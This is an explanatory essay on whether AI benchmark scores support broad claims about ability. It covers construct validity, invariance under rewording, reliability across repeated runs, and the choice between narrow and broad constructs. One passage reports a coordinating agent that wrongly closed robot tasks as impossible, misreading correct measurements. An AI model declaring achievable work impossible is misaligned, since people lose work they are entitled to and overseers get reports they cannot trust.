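# How broadly to define what an AI benchmark measures: construct invariance in capability evaluations

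## What a benchmark score shows and what it is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and regulators have started to rely on them. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. The result of a benchmark is a number, usually the share of questions the model got right. People almost always want that number because they want to know whether the model can do something broader, such as mathematics, writing software or reasoning, but inferring these abilities from the number requires assumptions that often nobody has checked.

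In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under the contest's time limits, and former medallists graded them without the olympiad's involvement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the same score with official certification.

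Salaudeen and colleagues consider two conclusions one might draw about a system that solves olympiad problems. They find it reasonable to conclude that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, because olympiad problems often call for undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. The more ambitious conclusion, that the system has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, seems much weaker to them. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and olympiad results reveal little about these.

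Even the modest conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The olympiad draws its problems from school topics (algebra, combinatorics, geometry, number theory), and a contestant can win gold without having studied matrices. So the medal supports the textbook claim only if whatever produced the proofs carries over to different material, which is reasonable to assume for a person but needs checking for a model.

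Developers tend to make the ambitious kind of statement. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 shows "human-level performance" in graduate exams and Anthropic's claim that Claude has "graduate-level reasoning capabilities".

### The terms, applied to one invented score

Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 mathematics questions correctly. The 200 questions and the marking rule make up the benchmark. Each question is an *item*, and the *score* is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

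To produce that score, someone had to choose the 200 questions, their wording and language, and whether to offer four options or leave a blank. A *facet* is any condition of testing, like these, that could have been different. Several facets are part of the *harness*, the software around the model during the test. The harness supplies the instructions and any tools, manages the model's memory on long tasks, and sets how many times the model may retry. The same model might score 155 if the harness included a calculator.

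A *criterion* is something that an observer can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises of a named textbook. A *construct* is an ability or property that the tester wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. Stanford HAI illustrates the difference with a model that does arithmetic accurately. The claim that the model can serve as a calculator is about a criterion, while the claim that it is intelligent is about a construct.

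*Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the stated construct. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what people take a score to mean, not of the test itself. The invented score of 140 may therefore be good evidence about school algebra and poor evidence about mathematical reasoning, even if the test was marked correctly. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, give the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which time a player at sudoku and then announce that the player is smarter than 95% of chief executives. Even if the timing is accurate, it doesn't show that the player is smarter.

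Some researchers want more than a degree of support for a test's validity. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, adopts a causal definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it produce the differences in scores. On this view, correlations alone are not enough to establish validity. The definition is attractive because it states what a measurement is supposed to be, but *Position* concedes that the causal link is hard to demonstrate. An evaluator who has to report on a model on a short deadline will still be working with degrees of support.

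### How a test can miss its construct

Messick named two threats to construct validity, and most complaints about benchmarks fall under one or the other.

*Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. If the 200 questions include no geometry, they underrepresent school mathematics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example. The AIME, an American competition that many AI developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Results on those problems would not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models struggle. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues that mathematics benchmarks favour problems with clear answers and established methods, while people who reason mathematically often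 have incomplete information and several valid ways to proceed.

*Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the named construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Similarly, if a benchmark accepts answers only in JSON, a strict data format, a model that reasons well but formats badly will look as if it cannot reason. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test, or when a language model's training data included the test questions (contamination). The two effects can also cancel out. A model might lose 15 of the 200 items to formatting and gain 15 from memory, and it would still score 140.

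What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is a proper part of "mathematical power", a broader construct that the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics had defined. So when an evaluator broadens the construct, some former contaminants become part of the target, and the test must cover more.

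GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, is a real example of this difficulty. Its creators presented it as useful for probing informal reasoning and said the problems are hard because they combine reading comprehension with logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, which the creators recognised as a possible confounder and handled by giving their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues examine the benchmark point by point and conclude that it is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though contamination has probably inflated scores over time. They are more reserved about extending that conclusion from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

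### Construct invariance, and what a broad claim costs

*Construct invariance* is the assumption that a result reflects the same construct, to the same degree, when conditions irrelevant to that construct change. If a score of 140 reflects mathematical reasoning, then renaming the people in the word problems, or asking for answers as sentences instead of letters, should barely change it. If the score falls to 110, some of the original 140 depended on the old names or format.

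A score can stay the same under every change the evaluator thought of and still reflect the wrong thing, for instance if the model has memorised a general recipe that fits all the versions. Not every drop counts against the assumption either, because the score should fall if the new version involves harder mathematics.

Psychometrics, the study of measuring mental abilities, has a similar established term, *measurement invariance*, which holds when people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, compares groups of questions while holding the population of models fixed, and describes its test as the item-side analogue of measurement invariance, not measurement invariance itself. "Construct invariance" is broader and covers wording, format and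 context as well as groups of test-takers, because a claim about a model's ability usually depends on all of them. Messick took a similarly broad view, treating how far a score's meaning holds across groups of people and across settings as a standing empirical question.

The narrowest claim about the invented model is that it answered 140 of these 200 questions correctly, in this harness, on this occasion. That claim needs almost no assumptions, but it is nearly useless to a school that wants a tutoring program, because the pupils will ask other questions. The claim that the model answers about 70% of questions of this kind tells the school something, provided that the 200 items resemble the ones its pupils will bring. The claim that the model can do school mathematics also assumes that wording, answer format and harness don't matter much. The claim that the model reasons mathematically assumes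 that the result carries over to problems unlike any on the test.

Broadening a claim about what a score shows makes it more useful, but each step adds an assumption that may be false. If five independent assumptions each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real assumptions are seldom independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but a claim that needs all five can't be more probable than the least probable of them.

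### What the authors of 445 benchmarks reported

The largest review of how much benchmark builders attend to this is by Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened the titles and abstracts and left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The screening seems to have been adequate, since in a hand-checked sample of 50 articles it wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

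The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles define the phenomenon they set out to measure ("phenomenon" is the review's word for the construct). They judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four benchmarks in ten therefore have a widely agreed definition. Some evidence of construct validity appears in 53.4% of the articles, though even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. Only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the invented model, an uncertainty estimate might be "70%, give or take about six points". Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a rival's 73% reflects a real difference.

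These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, and Bean and colleagues report their agreement as a kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which is moderate, but kappa was far lower on some of the questions that matter most here. The reviewers agreed on whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon 53.7% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is 2 × 0.537 − 1, or about 0.07. Kappa was 0.317 for whether a definition is contested and 0.305 for whether a paper assesses its benchmark's validity. The 78.2% is therefore best read as meaning that probably most of the papers define their phenomenon. The low agreement may also explain why Bean and colleagues wrote, in their magazine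 article about the review, that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition, which fits the published figure only on a stricter sense of "clear".

Reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definitions in 435 of 453 recorded answers (96%), with a kappa of 0.854. The high kappa is little evidence that reviewers could identify the exceptions, because they agreed on 93% of papers, and two people answering "yes" at random 96% of the time would agree on about 92%. A loose definition also makes it easier for claims to stay within scope.

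The review also stops at 2024, so it misses the benchmarks of the past two years, and it excludes those that companies release without peer review. It does not measure how often developers claim more than their scores support when they announce a model. There are examples of this, such as those Stanford HAI collected, but no comparable count.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the systematic lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". Salaudeen and colleagues disagree, because olympiad accuracy may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support a narrower claim. They are more convincing about the tests themselves. A paper without a validity argument may still describe a sound test, and GSM8K held up well as a measure of grade-school mathematics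 even though its link to reasoning in general remained unclear. *The Benchmark Trap* is more convincing about how benchmarks are used, because a narrow interpretation protects nobody if buyers, journalists and regulators hear only the broad one.

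## Listing the claims a score could support

Suppose the 200 mathematics questions, of which the invented model answered 140 correctly, are school word problems in English. Each question appears in only one wording, and the model answers by picking a letter from four options. The harness gives the model one attempt and no calculator. Anyone who wants to use the result should first list the claims they might make from it, because the assumptions are much easier to see in a list than in a phrase like "good at maths".

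| Claim | What it newly assumes |
|---|---|
| 1. The model answered 140 of these 200 items correctly, in this wording and this harness, on this occasion. | Only that the marking was right |
| 2. It would answer about 70% of new items written to the same rules, in the same harness. | The result holds across items from the same source and from one run to the next |
| 3. It would answer about 70% of such items in any ordinary wording. | The result holds across wordings that leave the mathematics alone |
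| 4. It would answer about 70% of school mathematics questions, with or without options and in any reasonable harness. | The result holds across answer formats, tools and retry rules |
| 5. It can reason mathematically. | The score reflects an ability that carries over to problems unlike any on the test |
| 6. It can reason. | The same ability serves subjects other than mathematics |

Some of these assumptions look doubtful even without further testing. If the model solved 120 items and guessed on the other 80, a quarter of its guesses would be right on average, adding 20 items for a score of 140. Without the answer options, it would score about 120, or 60%.

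Not every user needs the assumptions in this order. A school that will always run the model in one harness can ignore other harnesses, but it has to consider changes in wording because pupils phrase things differently. The two claims about reasoning are also harder to refute because they omit the 70% figure. For example, "it can reason mathematically" doesn't specify how many wrong answers would count against it.

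### Criterion or construct, and by what route

Salaudeen and colleagues sort claims by whether they are about a criterion or a construct, and by whether that is the property the test measured or a different one. If it is different, they also ask whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct.

The first four claims in the table are about a rate of correct answers, which is a criterion, and the two about reasoning are about constructs. The narrowest claim is about exactly what the test measured. Suppose the school wants to know whether the model would mark homework accurately. That is a different criterion, and there are two ways to argue from the benchmark score that the model would meet it. The direct way is to run several models on the benchmark, have each mark the same homework, and check whether the scores predict how accurately they mark. The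 indirect way is to argue that the score shows mathematical reasoning, that marking requires it, and that the model will therefore mark well.

The indirect argument holds only if both of its halves are true, and marking also requires the model to work out where a pupil went wrong, which the benchmark doesn't test. The direct argument depends only on the prediction being correct. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the psychometricians Lissitz and Samuelsen in holding that a test that reliably predicts an outcome may be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what construct it measures.

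The answers to the three questions determine what evidence a claim needs. Every claim needs a test that covers the relevant content and a result that holds in the settings the claim mentions. A claim about a different criterion also needs evidence that the score predicts it. A claim about a construct needs still more evidence. The parts of the test should relate to each other as the construct's definition implies, and the scores should agree with other tests of the construct without merely tracking something else, such as memory. Salaudeen and colleagues want these expectations set out in a nomological network, a stated set of relations between the construct, other constructs and observable tasks.

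Salaudeen and colleagues try the scheme on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would be little help. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders with web access and more than half an hour per question scored 34%. The claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences hardly depends on construct validity, but the questions may neglect some subfields and the result may not hold on similar tests. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally is harder to support, because GPQA has no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions and nobody had checked whether its scores predict results in real graduate examinations. The evidence for general reasoning has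 even larger gaps, since the benchmark does not separate reasoning from recall. Salaudeen and colleagues used only the evidence in the original GPQA paper and call their ratings subjective, so the example is more useful for showing how the method works than for judging GPQA.

The line between criterion and construct is also less sharp than the scheme suggests, because a claim about a criterion is only as definite as the rule for which cases count. Even a criterion as simple as "accuracy on school mathematics questions" requires the evaluator to decide which questions are school mathematics, and two evaluators using different syllabuses would measure different things under the same name.

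### Rival descriptions of the same items

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more general problem with an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if someone examines it before time t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before t, every emerald examined has been both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

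Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI evaluation. Success on a legal benchmark might be a case of "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions when the text comes with the question", or "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions can fit every scored item, but they lead to different predictions about how well the system will do when a lawyer asks it to find the current law and write a memo about it.

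The same goes for the invented model. The 200 items it was tested on are all school word problems. Suppose they also all use numbers below 1,000 and are of a type common on homework websites. The model gets about 70% right under each of these three descriptions, but an unusual problem about 48,315 bricks falls under only the first. Testing the model on ten times as many items written to the same rules would shrink the margin of error from about six percentage points to two, but it would not help us choose between the descriptions.

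Saul Kripke's version of the problem uses addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, present it through someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person's past answers fit addition, but they also fit *quus*, a function that equals x + y when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Nobody expects a person to be following quus, but it is more plausible that a model has learned a rule like it. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but that their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

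Goodman argued against simply choosing the simplest description that fits, because simplicity depends on the language, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word, because they would have to define it as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman relied instead on *entrenchment*, the record of a word's successful use in past predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, since the record may reflect a historical accident. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) argues that a real solution must explain in general why scientists treat some models as legitimate and reject others that fit the data equally well.

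Entrenchment seems a particularly weak defence for claims about AI. The phrase "can do mathematics" has predicted well for people, who rarely handle three-digit numbers well and then fail completely at five digits. The evaluator is still trying to find out whether it predicts as well for language models.

An evaluator can proceed without solving the riddle. Reynolds concludes only that evaluators should state their rule for extending a result so that others can test it. In practice, this means writing down the plausible rival descriptions and collecting items for which they predict different results. The school would learn more from fifty problems with large numbers than from another thousand with small ones.

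### Why two sound studies may not add up

A claim about a product in use usually draws on more than one study, and Reynolds's main argument is about how the studies join. Let Warr(C) mean that the evidence is good enough for inference C, given what someone wants to use it for. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where C₂ ∘ C₁ is the inference that runs C₁ first and then C₂. In words, the evidence can be good enough for each of two steps and still not be good enough for the two in sequence.

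Reynolds checks whether one inference can build on another by filling in a record for each inference's *source* (the cases someone observed) and another for its *target* (the cases the claim extends to). Each record has the same five fields, and the target of one inference must match the source of the next unless further evidence covers the difference. The records for the benchmark and a tutoring program that the school might build on the model could look like this.

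| Field | The benchmark result | The school's tutoring program |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | A program built on the model, with a teacher checking its explanations |
| Population | Items written to the benchmark's rules | Questions that pupils type in |
| Conditions | Four options, one attempt, no calculator | Open conversation, with a calculator |
| Outcome | The chosen letter matches the answer key | The explanation that reaches the pupil has no errors |
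| Period | The day of the test | The coming school year |

People would call both of these "school mathematics", yet they differ in every field.

Reynolds's examples come from legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the materials come with the question, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos that a research tool drafts. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are sound, because neither study tested whether the tool finds the right cases. If it misses a controlling authority on a fifth of requests, and the reviewers don't search for missing authorities, then a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both percentages are still true.

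Something similar has happened with real legal research products, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieve text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Two steps can also match in all five fields and still fail to join. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft memo (defective or not) and Z the state of the memo after review. The probability of a given final state for a given benchmark score is

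P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B).

One study might estimate P(D | B), how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, and another might estimate P(Z | D), how often review repairs a defective draft. But the formula uses P(Z | D, B), how often review repairs defective drafts from systems with that score. In general, P(Z | D) can replace it only if the benchmark score doesn't help predict whether review succeeds once we know the state of the draft.

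That condition could easily fail. High-scoring systems might mostly leave things out, which reviewers tend to miss, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers catch. Suppose a weak system produces 90 defects, of which reviewers catch 87, and a strong one produces 10, of which they catch 3. Reviewers then catch 90% of all defects. Someone who applied that rate to the strong system would expect reviewers to miss one of its defects, but they miss seven.

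### A legal-research audit, link by link

Reynolds also works through a full example with invented results. An Ontario law firm wants to use a research tool for two kinds of employment question: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. A lawyer will review every memo. The firm freezes the tool's configuration and tests it on 200 past requests of each kind. It decides beforehand to accept the tool for a kind of request only if no citation that can't be traced to a source remains after review, and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a substantive defect.

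One of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses was defective. The upper confidence bound was 2.35%, so the result supports the claim. When the testers added irrelevant but similar-looking cases to the search results, two memos were defective and the bound rose to 3.11%. The claim is unresolved for this condition because the data neither meet the standard nor show that the tool fails it. Eighteen memos on reasonable notice were defective and two bad citations remained, so the claim fails for that topic. The claim is also unresolved for later versions of the tool, since nobody tested one.

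None of this shows whether the underlying model's benchmark score was informative, because the firm tested only one tool, with one score, and so could not check whether higher scores go with fewer defects. Reynolds describes the local study as replacing the inference from the benchmark. The firm can use the tool on termination clauses without knowing whether the model has any general legal reasoning ability. The school could likewise try the tutoring program on its own pupils' questions.

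This principle is not new. Reynolds grants that the established approach to test validity, which treats validation as an argument with explicit steps, already accommodates it. The five fields are still useful because different organisations usually produce the studies and somebody else combines them later. Reynolds also acknowledges that an evaluator can rescue almost any failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. Writing the claim down before seeing the results makes that harder, but it also requires a new test whenever the claim changes.

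### Can, usually, reliably, cannot

The claims in the list differ in scope and can also differ in strength. "The model can solve problems like this" may mean that it has solved them under some condition, that it usually solves them, or that it solves them reliably. Another possible claim is that it cannot solve them at all. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between capabilities that are absent, partially present and robustly present, and notes that researchers typically settle conflicting claims informally, for instance by showing a surprising failure.

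Repeated runs make it possible to measure capability and reliability separately. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives each agent three attempts per task. It treats at least one success as a sign of capability, the average as expected performance, and three successes out of three as reliability. Many agents score two or three times as high on the most lenient measure as on the strictest.

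If a model has probability p of solving an item on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of k successes is pᵏ. Suppose two models both score 140 out of 200 on one run. The first always solves the same 140 items and fails the other 60, so over five runs it solves 70% of the items at least once and the same 70% every time. The second has a 70% chance on every item, so over five runs it solves about 99.8% of them at least once but only about 17% every time. The school would want to treat these models very differently, but they cannot be distinguished from a single run.

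Real systems can come close to the second pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of them at least once and 17.6% every time. The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average success, at 58%, but second on the share of tasks it completed in all 20 runs, at 47%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. These repeats all took place under fixed conditions, so even a perfect record would support "reliably" only for those conditions, and a claim that a model is reliable across different wordings of a task would require runs that vary the wording.

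"Can do it under some condition" is much easier to establish, because one success shows that such a condition exists. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call a success conclusive and treat it as a lower bound on what the system can do. That is right for a task nobody completes by luck, such as exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, but not for a four-option question, where a guess succeeds a quarter of the time. A memorised answer also shows only that the model can produce that answer. So a success supports the claim only if it would be hard to achieve without the claimed ability.

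"Cannot do it" is a claim about every condition, including untested ones. Even under one condition, repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't succeed. A model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against reading an estimate of zero as a true probability of zero. More attempts reduce this uncertainty but don't test other set-ups. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one security benchmark. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several.

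A model can also fail a task despite having the ability being tested. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model receives the word as a few chunks of text, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", not as separate letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Such explanations need a limit, or no failure would count against a model. *Deflating Deflationism* requires the explanation to be plausible and to account for the failure better than a lack of the ability would. An evaluator can often test this, for instance by putting spaces between the letters.

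Accurate data can still lead to a false conclusion that a system cannot do a task. *Skeptic* (2026) lists robot tasks that a coordinating agent had closed as impossible, although each reached at least 90% success in some other campaign. In several cases, the agent cited a correct measurement, such as a displacement of 1.9 centimetres, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The list includes only verdicts that later proved false, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

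Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a system's capabilities. This is logically correct, but failures across many varied set-ups still make an ability less likely, and an evaluator can report them as a bounded negative, such as "no success in 20 attempts under each of these eight set-ups, two of them with a calculator". How useful this evidence is depends on who will use the system. For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that it could be enough in principle if the evaluators were better than any attacker at drawing out what the model can do, but they doubt that current evaluations are that good. The school has an easier task because it only needs to know what the tutoring program does in the set-up its pupils will use.

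## Choosing between a narrow and a broad construct

The six claims on the list range from a count of correct answers to "it can reason", and an evaluator has to decide which one to aim for before designing any further tests. A narrow claim is easier to defend, but people usually want to learn from a score about something the test didn't contain. Physicists and psychologists argued about how to make this choice long before language models existed.

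### The case for narrow definitions

The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, took the most extreme narrow position. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and every existing gauge broke down. He had to keep devising new ways to measure pressure, which made him wonder what "pressure" meant where there was no way to measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedure for measuring it. This view became known as *operationalism*.

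Bridgman's main example was length. People measure everyday distances with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing light there and back, while the distance to a far star takes much more complicated reasoning (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). Bridgman thought that, strictly speaking, each procedure defined a different concept and should have its own name. He accepted a single name as a practical convenience if two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

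On this view, accuracy on word problems with four answer options and accuracy on the same problems with a blank to fill in are two different concepts. An evaluator could call both "school mathematics" only if the results agreed. For the hypothetical model, they would disagree if guessing had raised its multiple-choice score from about 60% to 70%.

Some critics of AI benchmarks recommend similarly narrow descriptions. In an interview for TechTalks' *Why we must rethink AI benchmarks* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender complained that benchmark creators write "visual understanding" when they mean sorting photographs from particular sources into a fixed number of classes, using labels from particular crowd-workers. Raji, Bender and colleagues develop this complaint at length in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

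They focus on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. ImageNet's categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped some because of licensing problems or awkward formats. The final set has no tasks on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean.

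These facts about selection are good evidence against the broad labels. Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset can represent a general ability because every dataset is finite and specific, but this seems too strong. A finite sample, such as a driving test, can support a general claim if someone chose it to represent the whole range of the ability. GLUE's tasks were not chosen that way.

Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to return to concrete, well-defined tasks. They note that the earliest benchmarks, in the 1960s, helped buyers choose between computers by running typical jobs on each machine. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

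### When the words are wider than the statistics

Yarkoni makes a related argument about psychology in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists usually state a hypothesis in words and test it with statistics. This is legitimate only if the words and the statistics refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and Yarkoni argues that they often don't.

Suppose a psychologist shows 100 people two angry faces and two calm ones, and finds that people look at the angry faces longer. The usual analysis treats the people as a random sample, which allows a conclusion about other people, but it treats the four faces as the only faces of interest. The psychologist then reports that angry faces hold attention, although the analysis covered only two particular angry faces. According to *The generalizability crisis*, few researchers treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples even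 when they clearly want to generalise over them, and this can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

The problem has shown up in brain imaging. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed data with the stimuli treated as a sample, and the standardised effects were much smaller than in the standard analysis. The paper attributes the difference to small sets of stimuli, and notes that most researchers would question a comparison of five people with five other people but routinely make the same mistake with stimuli.

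The margin of error for the invented model has the same limitation. The six-point margin on its 70% score was calculated by treating the 200 items as a sample of similar items. But the test used only one wording of each item, one answer format and one harness, and the margin doesn't cover how much the score would change with others. It is therefore not a valid margin for a claim about school mathematics in general.

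A researcher can make a claim match the statistics either by narrowing it or by testing more faces, so Yarkoni's argument doesn't show that claims have to be narrow.

### Why operationalism goes too far

The standard objection to operationalism is that every change of procedure would create a new concept. Changing "Ann has six apples" to "Bea has six apples" in a word problem would make it a test of a different ability. No two tests could measure the same ability, so their results couldn't confirm or contradict each other. A test also couldn't mismeasure its concept, because an answer key that listed 54 as the answer to 7 × 8 would be part of the concept rather than an error.

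Bridgman knew how detailed the description of a measurement could get. When he discussed measuring a moving streetcar with a metre stick, he asked whether the person with the stick should jump on from behind or let the car pick them up in front. The encyclopedia entry *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1962)* reports that he later weakened his position and accepted concepts that connect only indirectly with measuring operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus among philosophers against his original doctrine.

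His rule about overlapping procedures is still useful. An evaluator who wants to use one name for two tests can give both to the same models and see whether the results agree. But this shows agreement only over the range in which both tests were run, so two tests that agree on three-digit sums might disagree on six-digit ones.

### The case for broad definitions

Anyone who uses a benchmark score to decide something is generalising beyond the test, even if they describe the test very narrowly. A school that buys a tutoring program, for example, is judging how it will handle questions that pupils haven't asked yet. Harding and Sharadin point out that most capabilities people care about have no benchmark. Nobody is likely to build one for organising a particular person's calendar, so people estimate how well a model would do it from tests of more general abilities. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*,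 Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) quote the validity theorist Michael Kane, who observed that almost all interpretations of test scores go beyond the observations actually made.

Broad tests can also help predict many different outcomes, but when testing time is limited, covering more things means measuring each less accurately. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser discussed this tradeoff using two terms from communications engineering: *bandwidth*, the range of things a test provides information about, and *fidelity*, the accuracy of that information. The tradeoff became known as the *bandwidth–fidelity dilemma*.

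Suppose an evaluator can afford 200 mathematics items. If all of them are about fractions and the model gets 70% right, the margin of error for fractions is about six percentage points. If the evaluator spreads them evenly over ten topics, each topic gets 20 items, and a score of 70% on any one topic has a margin of about 20 points. The average over all ten still has a margin of about six. So the broad test measures the average reasonably well but is rather poor at showing where the model is weak.

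Psychologists who study hiring later argued about whether broad or narrow personality tests better predict job performance. In 1996 Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended broad traits, arguing that job performance is itself a mixture of many things. Sampo Paunonen and colleagues replied in 1999 that narrow traits can predict better and make the results easier to explain. A 2006 meta-analysis by Nicole Dudley and colleagues found that narrow parts of conscientiousness improved on predictions from the broad trait, but how much depended on the occupation and the aspect of performance being predicted.

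A little arithmetic shows why the outcome matters so much. Suppose there are four independent abilities, X₁ to X₄, each with the same variance, and a job requires all four equally. A broad test that measures their sum perfectly has a correlation of 1 with performance in the job, while a perfect test of X₁ alone has a correlation of only

1 / √4 = 0.5.

If the job requires only X₁, the two figures swap. If each pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, the lower figure rises to about 0.79, and the choice of test matters less.

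The school is like the employer who needs only X₁. A company that wants one model for dozens of office tasks has more use for a broad average. But the dispute was about people, and an evaluator would need data from many models to know how closely models' abilities correlate.

### Breadth without a hidden ability

A claim can cover many tasks without mentioning anything like intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think that evaluators should make claims of this kind. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence. *Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks, *stability* that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and *realism* that a real underlying capacity explains the results. They argue that evaluation needs only generality, which they first define as

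E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)],

where f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is the probability distribution of the tasks. In other words, generality is the average score on the tasks that come up, weighted by how often they do.

Models that score higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This has been cited as evidence against intelligence tests, but people may vote for a pleasant style, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which benchmark is the worse guide to practical usefulness.

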